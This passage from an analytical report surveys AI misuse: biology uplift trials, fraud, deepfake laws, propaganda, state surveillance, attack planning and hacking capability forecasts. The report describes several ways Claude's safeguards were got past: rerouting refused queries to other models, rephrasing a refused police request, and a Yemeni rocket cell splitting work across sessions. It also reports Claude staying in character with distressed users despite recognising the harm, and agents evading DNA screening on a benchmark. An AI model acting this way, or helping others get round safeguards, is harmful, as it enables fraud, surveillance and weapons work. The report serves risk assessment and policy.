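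The chat logs help explain the modest effect. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often suggested wrong sequences and supplies for assembling DNA, and novices could not easily spot these errors. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what a technique looks like. Forty percent of the people with AI never uploaded a picture of their work.

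In reflections published by the evaluation organisation METR (2026), one of the trial's senior authors says the result surprised many experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The author also warns that such trials may underestimate what AI can do outside them, because many participants are slow to learn how to use a model well. The trial could also overestimate what AI can do outside it, because it supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and tested the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project.

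### Why the trials disagree

The table sets these two studies beside other controlled trials. An "uplift" of two means that people with AI scored twice as high.

| Trial | Participants | Models | Task | Effect of AI in biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 biologists and students | GPT-4 | Written answers about making a biological threat | Small, not statistically significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Very small group of novices | Claude Opus 4 | Written plans for acquiring a weapon | Uplift of 2.53 |
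| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Mid-2025 | Written and computer tasks | Uplift of 4.16 |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Mid-2025 | Laboratory work | No significant effect on completing the core tasks |
| Amazon, 2026 | 527 non-experts, across four weapon types | Unreleased Amazon model | Written attack plans | No material uplift |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 33 biologists with doctorates | Claude Mythos Preview and others | Written virology plans | Score of 0.64 with AI, 0.37 without |

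The contrast between Zhang's study and the Active Site trial is the easiest to interpret, because both used novices and models released at about the same time. The main difference was the task. A participant taking a written test can copy the correct answer from the model, but a participant in a laboratory still has to carry out the work after getting the answer.

But the difference between writing and laboratory work cannot explain everything, because the Amazon trial was also a written exercise. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, asked people with some basic science education to plan an attack as an invented attacker. In the biological, chemical and radiological scenarios, the attacker was a lone man with $7,500. Some participants planned with the model from the start, some planned without it,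 and some wrote a plan alone and then revised it with the model. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

The Amazon team counted uplift as "material" only if the model clearly improved both new and revised plans, by at least a tenth of the scoring scale. Only plans for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material, met this test. After Amazon changed the model's training and filters, a retest found that the model no longer crossed the threshold. Biology showed the least uplift of the four domains, although experts rated the model's biological instruction as equal to an expert's in 19% of cases. Such a strict test avoids false alarms, but it can also miss a real but moderate benefit.

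The trial of Claude Opus 4 suggests the opposite. Gupta and colleagues list its effect as 2.53, but Zhang and colleagues say that earlier trials of this kind had only eight to ten participants. In groups that small, one or two unusually able people can change the result. Reflection, which makes the open-weight model Beam, also ran a small trial with novices and found no material uplift. This result is mildly reassuring, since anyone can remove the model's safeguards, but a trial this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

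The age of the models tested also matters. The trials of 2023 and 2024, including one by RAND that found no significant difference in the quality of attack plans, used models that are now several generations old. In 2026, biologists with doctorates gained substantially from newer models, though none of their plans was fully workable. It is unclear how much of that gain comes from better models and how much from more skilled users, since experts ask more precise questions and are more likely to notice a wrong answer. The METR post calls for trials with teams of experts to start now, because they will be harder to run than novice trials and may matter more for the worst attacks.

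The Active Site trial is more than a year old. Progress may be slower in the laboratory than it was in RAND's hacking study, because an agent cannot take over the physical work unless it can control suitable robots. Even so, the 2025 result may not describe the models of late 2026.

### How much hands-on skill matters

Biosecurity experts have long argued that making a pathogen takes tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. If they are right, improving written instructions helps a novice only up to a point.

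In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that the need for tacit skill is overrated as a barrier and that relying on it creates a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian extremist who, without formal training, carried out the difficult chemistry needed to make explosives. Past efforts to write down how to produce viruses also suggest to them that words can convey much of this supposedly tacit skill. They questioned three models from 2024 and concluded that all three gave accurate guidance for recovering live poliovirus from commercially made DNA.

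Their case has two weak points. First, they chose the bomb-maker as an example because he succeeded, so his success is weak evidence of how many others would fail, and making explosives is different from working with living cells. Second, when an expert judges a model's instructions accurate, this shows that the model can describe the procedure correctly, but not that a novice could follow it. The Active Site trial tested whether novices could do so with newer models, and most participants failed.

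The trial supports the tacit-knowledge view less than its headline result suggests. Growing cells was expected to depend most on manual skill, yet more than half of the novices managed it without AI. Far fewer succeeded at assembling DNA, where part of the difficulty was choosing the right sequences and supplies. That is largely a knowledge problem, and the models made it worse by giving wrong answers. If later models make fewer such mistakes, they could help more people complete that stage without any improvement in manual skill.

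The two sides are also partly answering different questions. A trial measures how an average participant does, while a biological attack might need only one unusually determined person. Nine of the 153 novices completed the core tasks within eight weeks, and five of those nine had no AI. The novices had a good laboratory, and their harmless virus was easier to work with than a dangerous one would be, but the result is still evidence that people without scientific training can do such work. Hands-on skill probably still stops most beginners, but it is a weaker barrier than many people assumed, and AI may be weakening it further.

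### Scientists who used Claude

Trials test what people could do with a model, but in September 2026 Anthropic described what some biologists had actually done with Claude. Anthropic believes it was the first company to publish evidence of possible misuse of its own service for biological weapons.

The five cases involved working scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Several of the scientists had ties to state or military institutions. They or their suppliers got access through resellers, private networks or disguised accounts. The research covered subjects including viruses, toxins and venoms, and was dual-use, meaning it could help protect people or harm them.

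The safeguards worked unevenly. In one case, a filter blocked requests for help with a grant application for research to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The requests came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator returned within days, and the developer changed the platform to send refused questions to more permissive models from other companies. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the developer described as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude later helped edit the project's research papers as well.

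A second researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited this work to its weakest ones, which mostly gave clerical help with analysis, study design and writing. A reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, an entire grant application on viruses related to smallpox. The filter allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The filter also did little to hinder two projects on toxins and venoms, because it was designed to keep novices away from known weapons. The people on these projects were specialists looking for new compounds, mostly with medical aims.

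The headline of ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), which carried an Associated Press report, was stronger than the cases justified. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but Claude had already helped in most of the five cases.

The cases also don't show that anyone wanted a weapon. Anthropic says it is not claiming that the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names partly to protect them. Hiding one's identity is weak evidence of bad intent in a country where everyone has to do so to use the service. If the scientists didn't intend harm, some or all of these cases may not be misuse. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

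The leaders of a weapons programme can hide its purpose even from the people who work on it. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive. A model that receives only one scientist's questions has even less information about their purpose. Anthropic concludes that developers should give access to their models' most advanced biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution they have checked.

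David Stiefel, a biosecurity expert, writes in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* that people should neither dismiss these findings nor overreact to them, and that there is now clear evidence some actors will try to misuse AI. For biology, that claim goes further than the cases, which establish only that scientists doing risky research want frontier models enough to evade controls, and that some of them get useful help.

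### Chemical weapons

Chemical weapons pose a smaller risk of runaway harm, because a poison does not multiply or spread from person to person. To hurt more people, an attacker generally has to make and deliver more of it, so production remains a major obstacle even with a good recipe.

AI can suggest poisons. Researchers changed the goal of a model built to find safe medicines so that it looked for toxic molecules instead. Within hours, it had listed tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons and new compounds. An attacker would still have to obtain the chemicals, and one who can already choose from known agents may gain little from new ones. New compounds would matter more to a well-equipped state, and to anyone trying to evade controls that name particular chemicals.

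In Amazon's trial, experts rated the model's chemistry instruction as equal to an expert's in 69% of cases, far more often than in biology. Yet people with access to the model did not produce technically better plans. The model helped them somewhat in revising the non-scientific parts of their plans, but not enough to count as material uplift.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Many laboratories order their DNA from companies, which build it from a sequence the laboratory sends. An attacker who wants to build a virus from its published sequence may have to do the same, which gives the company a chance to stop them.

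To screen an order, a DNA synthesis company's software compares each sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. If it finds a close match, the company can check who the customer is and why they need the DNA, and refuse the order if the answers are unsatisfactory. This works whether or not the customer used AI, and even if they used an open-weight model without safeguards.

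As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an attacker who must order DNA has a 1% chance of success, and AI raises this to 3%. If screening stops nine in ten such orders, the chance falls to 0.3%, below the original 1%. The Active Site trial could not measure this kind of protection because the organisers supplied the materials.

AI design tools threaten screening that relies on sequence similarity. Two proteins can do the same job with quite different sequences, and AI is good at finding such alternatives. In one harmless example, a model designed working versions of an enzyme that shared as little as 31% of their sequence with natural ones. If someone redesigned a dangerous protein in this way, software that looks only for close matches might miss it. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents tested on *ABC-Bench* did better than the median expert at a task that involved evading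 screening. Safeguards therefore need to check a sequence's likely function as well as its similarity to known sequences.

Screening DNA orders also misses DNA that laboratories make on site with benchtop machines, which they can now buy. Unless screening is built into these machines, there may be none. A laboratory that already has samples of a virus also does not need to order its genome. The bird flu researcher in Anthropic's report probably worked with a group that had such samples, so screening DNA orders might not have affected that project.

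## Fraud, sexual imagery, propaganda, surveillance and attack planning

Researchers have to estimate the danger of biological misuse mostly from tests and trials. Fraud, fake sexual images, propaganda and state surveillance already have victims, and some attackers have asked chatbots for help with ordinary bombs. The main difficulty with these misuses is working out how much of the harm AI has added.

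### Fraud and impersonation

Deceiving a stranger takes time, so scammers used to choose between sending one crude message to thousands of people and working on a few people individually. AI lets them target thousands of people individually. Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, found that a model could write a deceptive email tailored to a person using as few as ten of that person's public Instagram posts.

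Saving time matters most in scams that depend on long conversations. In romance-baiting, someone befriends or courts a victim online for weeks, then steers them into a fake investment. Criminal groups run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, where they force trafficked people to write the messages. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked only on finding victims and winning their trust. They did this by text message, largely from scripts, and a language model can do much of this work.

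All 34 insiders whom the team interviewed from late 2024 onwards said workers used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in a victim's messages to get a suggested reply, and translated their own messages into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Italian, so a compound could target people whose language nobody there spoke. They used face-swapping software for the short video calls that served as proof of identity. But senior staff still took over to get the money, and insiders said trafficked labour was cheaper than paying for a model to replace it.

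Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could win trust by itself. They had 22 volunteers text with two new acquaintances for a week. The volunteers believed both were people, but one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded about ten volunteers (46%) and the human about four (18%). The experiment shows that a model can gain a stranger's trust over several days. It is weak evidence that a model does this better than an experienced criminal, because the human partners had only six hours of training and the two partners recommended different apps.

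Anthropic found that a studio in China had built more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human, and used Claude for most of the conversations. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. Users paid to keep chatting. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make video calls and follow users on social media, since Claude could do neither. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, with little sign of the fraud. In a few cases Claude's written reasoning identified the harm but Claude stayed in character, including with users who had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress.

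The best official figures on losses are from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which received 22,364 complaints mentioning AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million (IC3 2026). The table compares these losses with all reported losses, using IC3's totals by type of crime and the overall total from PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*.

| Type of crime | AI-related losses | All losses | AI-related share |
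|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7% |
| Fake emails from bosses or suppliers | $30 million | $3 billion | 1% |
| Fake technical or customer support | $19 million | $2.1 billion | 1% |
| Romance and other trust scams | $19 million | $929 million | 2% |
| All reported crime | $893 million | $20.9 billion | 4% |

Scams in which a relative seems to call in distress account for only a little over $5 million in losses, although cloned voices get much of the publicity. The real share of fraud that involves AI is probably well above 4%, because most victims cannot tell whether a model wrote the messages they received. This is clearest in romance scams, where only 2% of losses are labelled as involving AI, although every recent insider in the compounds described daily use of it. But many of the labelled scams would have happened without AI, and some may only have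 mentioned it, for example by offering shares in a fake AI company.

INTERPOL (2026) says that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* gives nearly the same ratio from the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis, though for revenue rather than profit. Scam operations with visible payments to sellers of AI tools took in $3.2 million on average, compared with $719,000 for the others, but large operations may simply be more likely to buy AI tools. The AI-linked operations also received nine times as many transfers a day. If both kinds ran for equally long, each of their transfers was worth about half as much, which suggests that AI helped them reach more people rather than take more from each.

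INTERPOL expects fraud to grow significantly over the next three to five years, mainly because of AI, according to Gulf News' *Financial frauds cost global economy over $442 billion in 2025*. Gressel and colleagues expect scam compounds to automate the early stages of their scams as models get cheaper and police raids make large workforces riskier to keep. Automation would remove the need to hold workers captive, but also the main limit on how many victims criminals can target at once.

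### Sexual imagery and the delay before the laws

Faking a sexual image of a real person used to take skill with editing software. AI apps can now do it from an ordinary photograph, so anyone with a picture on social media could be a target. These images are the clearest case of a norm that came only after the harm, because the dates are well known.

In late 2017, a Reddit user began posting pornographic videos with famous actresses' faces swapped in, and a free app for making them appeared early the next year. By September 2019, the security firm Deeptrace had counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96% of them pornographic. Countries passed laws later, some much faster than others.

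| Event | Date | Years after the first fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Face-swapped pornography appears on Reddit | Late 2017 | 0 |
| Deeptrace counts more than 14,000 deepfake videos | September 2019 | Nearly 2 |
| South Korea bans making or spreading sexual deepfakes | June 2020 | 2.5 |
| England and Wales ban sharing them | January 2024 | 6 |
| The United States bans publishing them (Take It Down Act) | May 2025 | 7.5 |
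| US platforms must remove reported images within 48 hours | May 2026 | 8.5 |

The delay before legislation, counted from Deeptrace's figures instead of the first fakes, was nine months in South Korea and more than five and a half years for US federal law, though some American states acted from 2019. During those years, the tools went from swapping faces in videos to generating fake nudes from photographs of classmates.

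A law passed quickly can still be too narrow, as South Korea's ban on sexual deepfakes was. In 2024, students and teachers there discovered that Telegram groups were circulating sexual deepfakes of them. Parliament then extended the ban to people who possess or watch such material.

England and Wales outlawed realistic computer-generated child abuse images in 1994, decades before image models existed. The law gave police and hotlines a clear basis for acting as soon as AI images appeared, but it did not stop people from making them.

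The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and gets it taken down, has monitored AI-generated versions since early 2023. It has published three very different growth rates for 2025. Realistic AI images and videos rose by 14% to 8,029 (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). Reports containing them rose from 193 to 491 (*Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%*, 2026). Videos alone rose from 13 to 3,443 (*Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM*, 2026).

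These figures are compatible. A 14% rise to 8,029 implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them still images. If the 2025 total includes the 3,443 videos, still images fell by about a third while videos rose from almost none to over 40% of what the charity found. The main change was therefore a shift from still images to video. All three figures count what one hotline found, which depends on where its analysts looked, so they don't measure how much of this material exists.

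The 1994 law covered the images but not the software that makes them. In February 2025, the British government announced that it would ban AI tools designed to produce child abuse imagery. That was two and a half years after the release of Stable Diffusion, the first widely used open-weight image generator. Copies of such tools were already circulating, but a ban can still deter people from selling or keeping them.

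### Propaganda and its audience

AI has made propaganda very cheap to produce. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages, often rewriting the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. A man working alone in rural Bangladesh used software he named "fake_news_3.py" to request invented stories from AI in fixed batches, for livestreams aimed at villagers with limited literacy.

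Anthropic reports that most of the propaganda it found drew little or no genuine engagement. A Kenyan operation that ordered political posts in batches of 50 never reached anyone beyond its own circle of fake accounts and local influencers. Engagement was low partly because Anthropic closed several operations before they could build an audience, so its cases probably understate what such campaigns can achieve when nobody interrupts them. Early closure doesn't explain every case, though, since the French network had months to find readers.

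The propaganda that did reach people mostly went through outlets that already had an audience. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write daily material for a local radio station, and staff at Russian state media used it to write articles and on-screen captions. In these cases AI replaced editorial work.

Experiments on persuasion measure what happens once a person is already listening. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment before the 2024 US presidential election in which voters talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates. The chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Similar experiments in Canada and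 Poland produced shifts of about 10 points. These effects are large by the standards of political advertising, but the participants had agreed to have the conversation, whereas a propagandist has to get voters to start one.

An Iranian opposition network got around this problem by having an AI agent read about 8,400 posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI. Its members also compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. Operations like this reach far fewer people than a fake news site, but those people are already paying attention and think they are talking to someone they trust. If AI propaganda starts to change many minds, it will more likely do so through such conversations than through more articles.

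### Surveillance by states

Spying on a population produces far more material than officials can read. The analysts who translate, sort and summarise it are expensive, and their number has limited how many targets a security service can follow. Anthropic describes a Chinese religious affairs unit that once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. The files covered Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Taiwanese Presbyterians and members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. A template called for each target's scandals and anything officials could use as leverage.

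Anthropic gives no staff numbers, so the labor saved can't be calculated, and the thousands of files produced each month may not all be accurate. Other cases also suggest that AI reduces the labor surveillance requires. An Iranian unit analyzed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts. A China-based operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to write to possible informants in Syrian dialect and to translate their replies as they arrived. In Mali, one consultant used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards across all three of the country's mobile networks and writes a dossier on any phone number.

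Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that AI makes state surveillance cheaper but doesn't change whom governments target. That fits the cases so far, but governments may start targeting more people. When compiling a file takes minutes instead of an analyst's week, ordinary members of a congregation become worth watching, just as cheaper attacks make small companies worth hacking. Some of the Chinese targets were already private citizens.

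Governments support norms against fraud, since almost every state bans it and has police to enforce the ban. But when the user is a government, the body that would enforce the norm is the one breaking it. Malian law requires a court order before anyone discloses certain phone records, but the consultant designed the system to get around this requirement and removed the warrant check from the part that writes dossiers. In China, monitoring dissidents is official policy, so the officials involved probably broke no rule that Chinese courts would enforce.

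That leaves the developer, whose strongest penalty is closing the account. Klein told Axios that some users move to open models when Anthropic's safeguards get in their way. The Malian system already ran on local models, so banning the consultant stopped further design work but not the surveillance. Claude also refused inconsistently. It turned down the Iranian units' explicit requests to profile people but often helped them write software to do it. In another case, it refused to write a Chinese police report, but after the user rephrased the request, it gave guidance that named ten private citizens for "control".

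Defining exactly what the norm should forbid is also hard. Democratic governments use the same techniques against terrorists and spies, and CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from a Washington think tank, predicts that AI will strengthen counterterrorism, often at substantial risk to privacy. A workable norm would have to depend on who is being watched, for what reason and under whose supervision. A request for a model to summarise 25 social media posts does not reveal any of this, and few governments want outsiders to check it.

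### Attack planning with ordinary weapons

AI developers have focused much of their counterterrorism work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*, the defence analyst Ryan Brobst argues that they are neglecting the more likely danger of attacks with guns and explosives, which terrorists already use to kill thousands of people a year. He notes that police called the January 2025 bombing of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device. Islamic State has circulated a guide to AI tools among its supporters. CSIS also cites a November 2025 bombing in Delhi. Indian investigators say the main suspect learned about making a rocket bomb from YouTube and ChatGPT.

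Most of this information was available before. A chatbot can gather it in one place, translate it and answer follow-up questions, which helps attackers because many attacks fail through incompetence. Brobst compares the Boston Marathon bombing, which he says killed 5 people, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168, and attributes most of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics. But the Oklahoma City bombers got their knowledge from military training and printed manuals. The example shows what a competent attacker can do, but it doesn't show that a chatbot would have made the Boston bombers equally competent.

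CSIS expects a smaller effect, one that is "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Terrorist groups tend to avoid new methods, because a failed experiment wastes money and can expose the whole network. Guns and a few kinds of bomb accounted for over 80% of attacks in the past decade, and groups keep using them because they work. AI cannot calm a nervous attacker or build trust within a cell. CSIS therefore expects a modest rise in the competence of low-skilled attackers and few additional sophisticated attacks.

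Islamic State's record supports this view. According to Broekaert and Clarke in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, the group became expert at car bombs by trial and error, then lost much of that skill in 2017 as its engineers died in the battle for Mosul. Written instructions did not replace them. In 2025, the group's Afghan branch told its followers that using AI was a personal religious duty, but soon had to retract the claim. Its practical advice was mostly banal, such as using chatbots to think of ideas for a modest-fashion business. Broekaert and Clarke conclude that AI makes the more likely kinds of terrorism only moderately worse, but they warn that small gains can add up.

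Brobst and CSIS could both be right, since one addresses how likely the harm is and the other how large each change will be. Suppose ordinary weapons kill 5,000 people a year and AI raises that by 10%, or 500 deaths. Suppose AI also adds a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an engineered epidemic that kills a million people, or 1,000 expected deaths a year. The epidemic is then the larger risk, although it will probably never happen. If the added chance is one in ten thousand, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year and ordinary weapons are the larger risk. Nobody knows the chance well enough to say which risk is larger, so the fact that ordinary attacks are more likely is a good reason to work on them but does not show that they deserve equal priority.

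Anthropic now tests its models on conventional weapons tasks and has added filters for high-yield explosives and weapons development. Brobst wants developers to go further and restrict the translation of weapons manuals, but this would also affect soldiers, historians and bomb-disposal teams.

Anthropic's cases suggest that organised groups may gain more than lone attackers. A cell in northern Yemen, which already had hardware and some expertise, used Claude in place of software engineers to work on a guided rocket. It gave several copies of the model separate jobs, such as writing code and reviewing it. Filters blocked many requests, but the cell hid its purpose and split the work across sessions. It then test-fired a rocket, but the test appears to have failed, and within hours the cell was asking Claude why. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the cell had built simulation software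 that ran without Claude.

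## Forecasts drawn from capability trends

People writing a norm against a misuse need a rough idea of when the misuse will become serious, so that they can have the norm in place first. For hacking, researchers estimate this by measuring how fast models improve and extending the trend. They usually measure the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The evaluation organisation METR developed the method for software engineering, and Peters (2025) applied it to hacking in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*. Peters sees clarity as its main benefit. A policymaker who has never heard of any hacking benchmark can still understand that a model succeeds half the time at hacking tasks that take an expert six minutes.

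### Measuring a time horizon

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes its method in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026. The method starts with a set of self-contained hacking tasks, such as breaking into a website or working out what a compiled program does. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* puts the number of tasks at 95. Human experts were timed doing more than a third of the tasks, and experts estimated how long the rest would take.

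Next, AISI runs each model on the tasks and records how often the model succeeds. AISI stops each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) so that results are comparable across models.

Models usually succeed less often as tasks get longer. Researchers fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (L / H₅₀)ᵏ)

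Here L is the length of the task, H₅₀ is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the time horizon at any other success rate. For 80%, it is H₅₀ divided by 4^(1/k), which can be several times shorter than the 50% horizon. For example, if k is 1 and a model's 50% horizon is 64 minutes (invented numbers), its 80% horizon is 16 minutes.

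The last step is to plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the time since then and d is the doubling time. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year if d is 8 months and 5.9-fold if d is 4.7 months.

### AISI's estimates

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR's data on software tasks gave a similar figure of 4.2 months. AISI then tested Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which performed well above both trends.

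AISI put the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. The table extends that figure using each doubling time to show the size of the gap.

| | d = 8 months | d = 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon after 8 months (May 2026) | 32 minutes | 52 minutes |
| Horizon after 12 months (September 2026) | 45 minutes | 94 minutes |
| Horizon reaches 20 hours | Late 2029 | Early 2028 |

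By May 2026, Mythos Preview was succeeding on every attempt at the suite's six longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth after AISI removed the token limit.

In *More compute, more capability*, from about the start of July, AISI estimated the frontier models' 80% horizon at roughly two hours with the same token limit, so the results on the long tasks don't mean that it was above eight hours. The estimate is probably lower than those results suggest because the curve is fitted to the whole suite, which includes some tasks that people do quickly but models fail. But even two hours is more than the faster trend gave for September. Going from 16 minutes to two hours in nine months implies a doubling time of about three months.

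The last row of the table, twenty hours, matters most to anyone using a trend to decide when to set a norm. A human expert would need about that long for one of AISI's simulated network attacks, which Mythos Preview had completed in 6 of 10 attempts by May 2026. The comparison makes the trend look less accurate than it is, because the model had a far larger token budget and succeeded less than 80% of the time. Still, a government that had used either curve to decide when to prepare for such attacks would have been at least a year and a half late.

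### Lyptus Research's estimates

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, ran a separate study with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the length of tasks AI models can complete has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months since 2024. GPT-2 could do 30-second tasks in 2019, and by early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex could do tasks of about three hours.

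These are 50% horizons, so they are not directly comparable with AISI's. The doubling times are easier to compare and fairly close: 5.7 months for Lyptus since 2024, 4.7 months for AISI since late 2024, and about 5 months in Peters's earlier study.

The studies agree much less about how long a task models can do at a given time. Peters found a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models of mid-2025. Doubling every five months would have taken that to about 18 minutes by February 2026, a tenth of what Lyptus found for models released around then. Some of the difference may be real acceleration, but the studies' methods also matter. Peters gave each model a single attempt, relied heavily on AI to estimate how long tasks take people, and drew all the longer tasks from hacking competitions. A study that underestimates every model's horizon by half will still find the right doubling time, but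 its forecast of when models reach a particular horizon will be late by one doubling time.

### The effect of the computing budget

The error from token limits was small for older models but is larger for newer ones, which make better use of additional computing. AISI says that many older models soon got stuck, so a larger budget mostly made a failed attempt more expensive. Newer models can detect a mistake, go back and try something else.

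In Lyptus's tests, raising the token limit for GPT-5.3 Codex from 2 million to 10 million increased the model's 50% horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. When AISI raised its limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the 80% horizon at the frontier went from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite, as described in May, takes 12 hours.

The larger budget changes the trend as well as the level. AISI found that the trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. If the same correction applied to the 4.7-month estimate, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months, and horizons would grow 17-fold a year instead of sixfold.

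AISI also found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a person needs for it. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which matter most for forecasting serious attacks.

The right budget depends on what an attacker would spend. When OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network, its median run used 73 million tokens and cost $168. At that price, 2.5 million tokens cost about $6. Few criminals would abandon a promising break-in after spending $6, so the estimates with the larger budget are a better guide to what a determined attacker could do. The smaller budget is still useful for comparing models.

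### Simulated attacks on whole networks

Short tasks test separate skills, but a real intrusion requires an attacker to combine many of them and recover from failures. AISI tests whether models can do this with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to attack by itself. It has too few ranges to calculate time horizons from them.

| Range | What the model attacks | Results |
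|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network, in 32 steps | Mythos Preview: 6 of 10 attempts; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system, in 7 steps | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A company network with stronger security and no planted weakness | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

The first two rows are from May 2026, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes both ranges. The third is from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026.

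AISI had left a route for the model to find in its earlier ranges, but it left none in Zero Energy, a network that the security company SpecterOps helped to build. The model started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to obtain the encoded password of an administrator in the research department. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its ranges before. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, while its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

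AISI had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to last much longer, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The five hours in the headline is the time of the fastest of the twelve runs.

A mistake in the router's settings made the test easier than AISI intended, because the models could reach internal systems without having to break in first. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services. OpenAI's usual safeguards against hacking were off, so the result shows the models' capabilities rather than what a member of the public could get them to do.

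Other features of the test could make the models look weaker than they are. Zorz notes that better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" for such reasons.

In May, AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. The results since then favour a faster trend. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Mythos 5, a June model, could not complete AISI's hardest range, so the Astra models were a further advance within months. Thesis9 reports that AISI raised its forecasts repeatedly during 2026 and saw no sign of a slowdown. But the ranges can't be used to estimate a new doubling time, because nobody has measured how much harder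 Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

### What the curve cannot date

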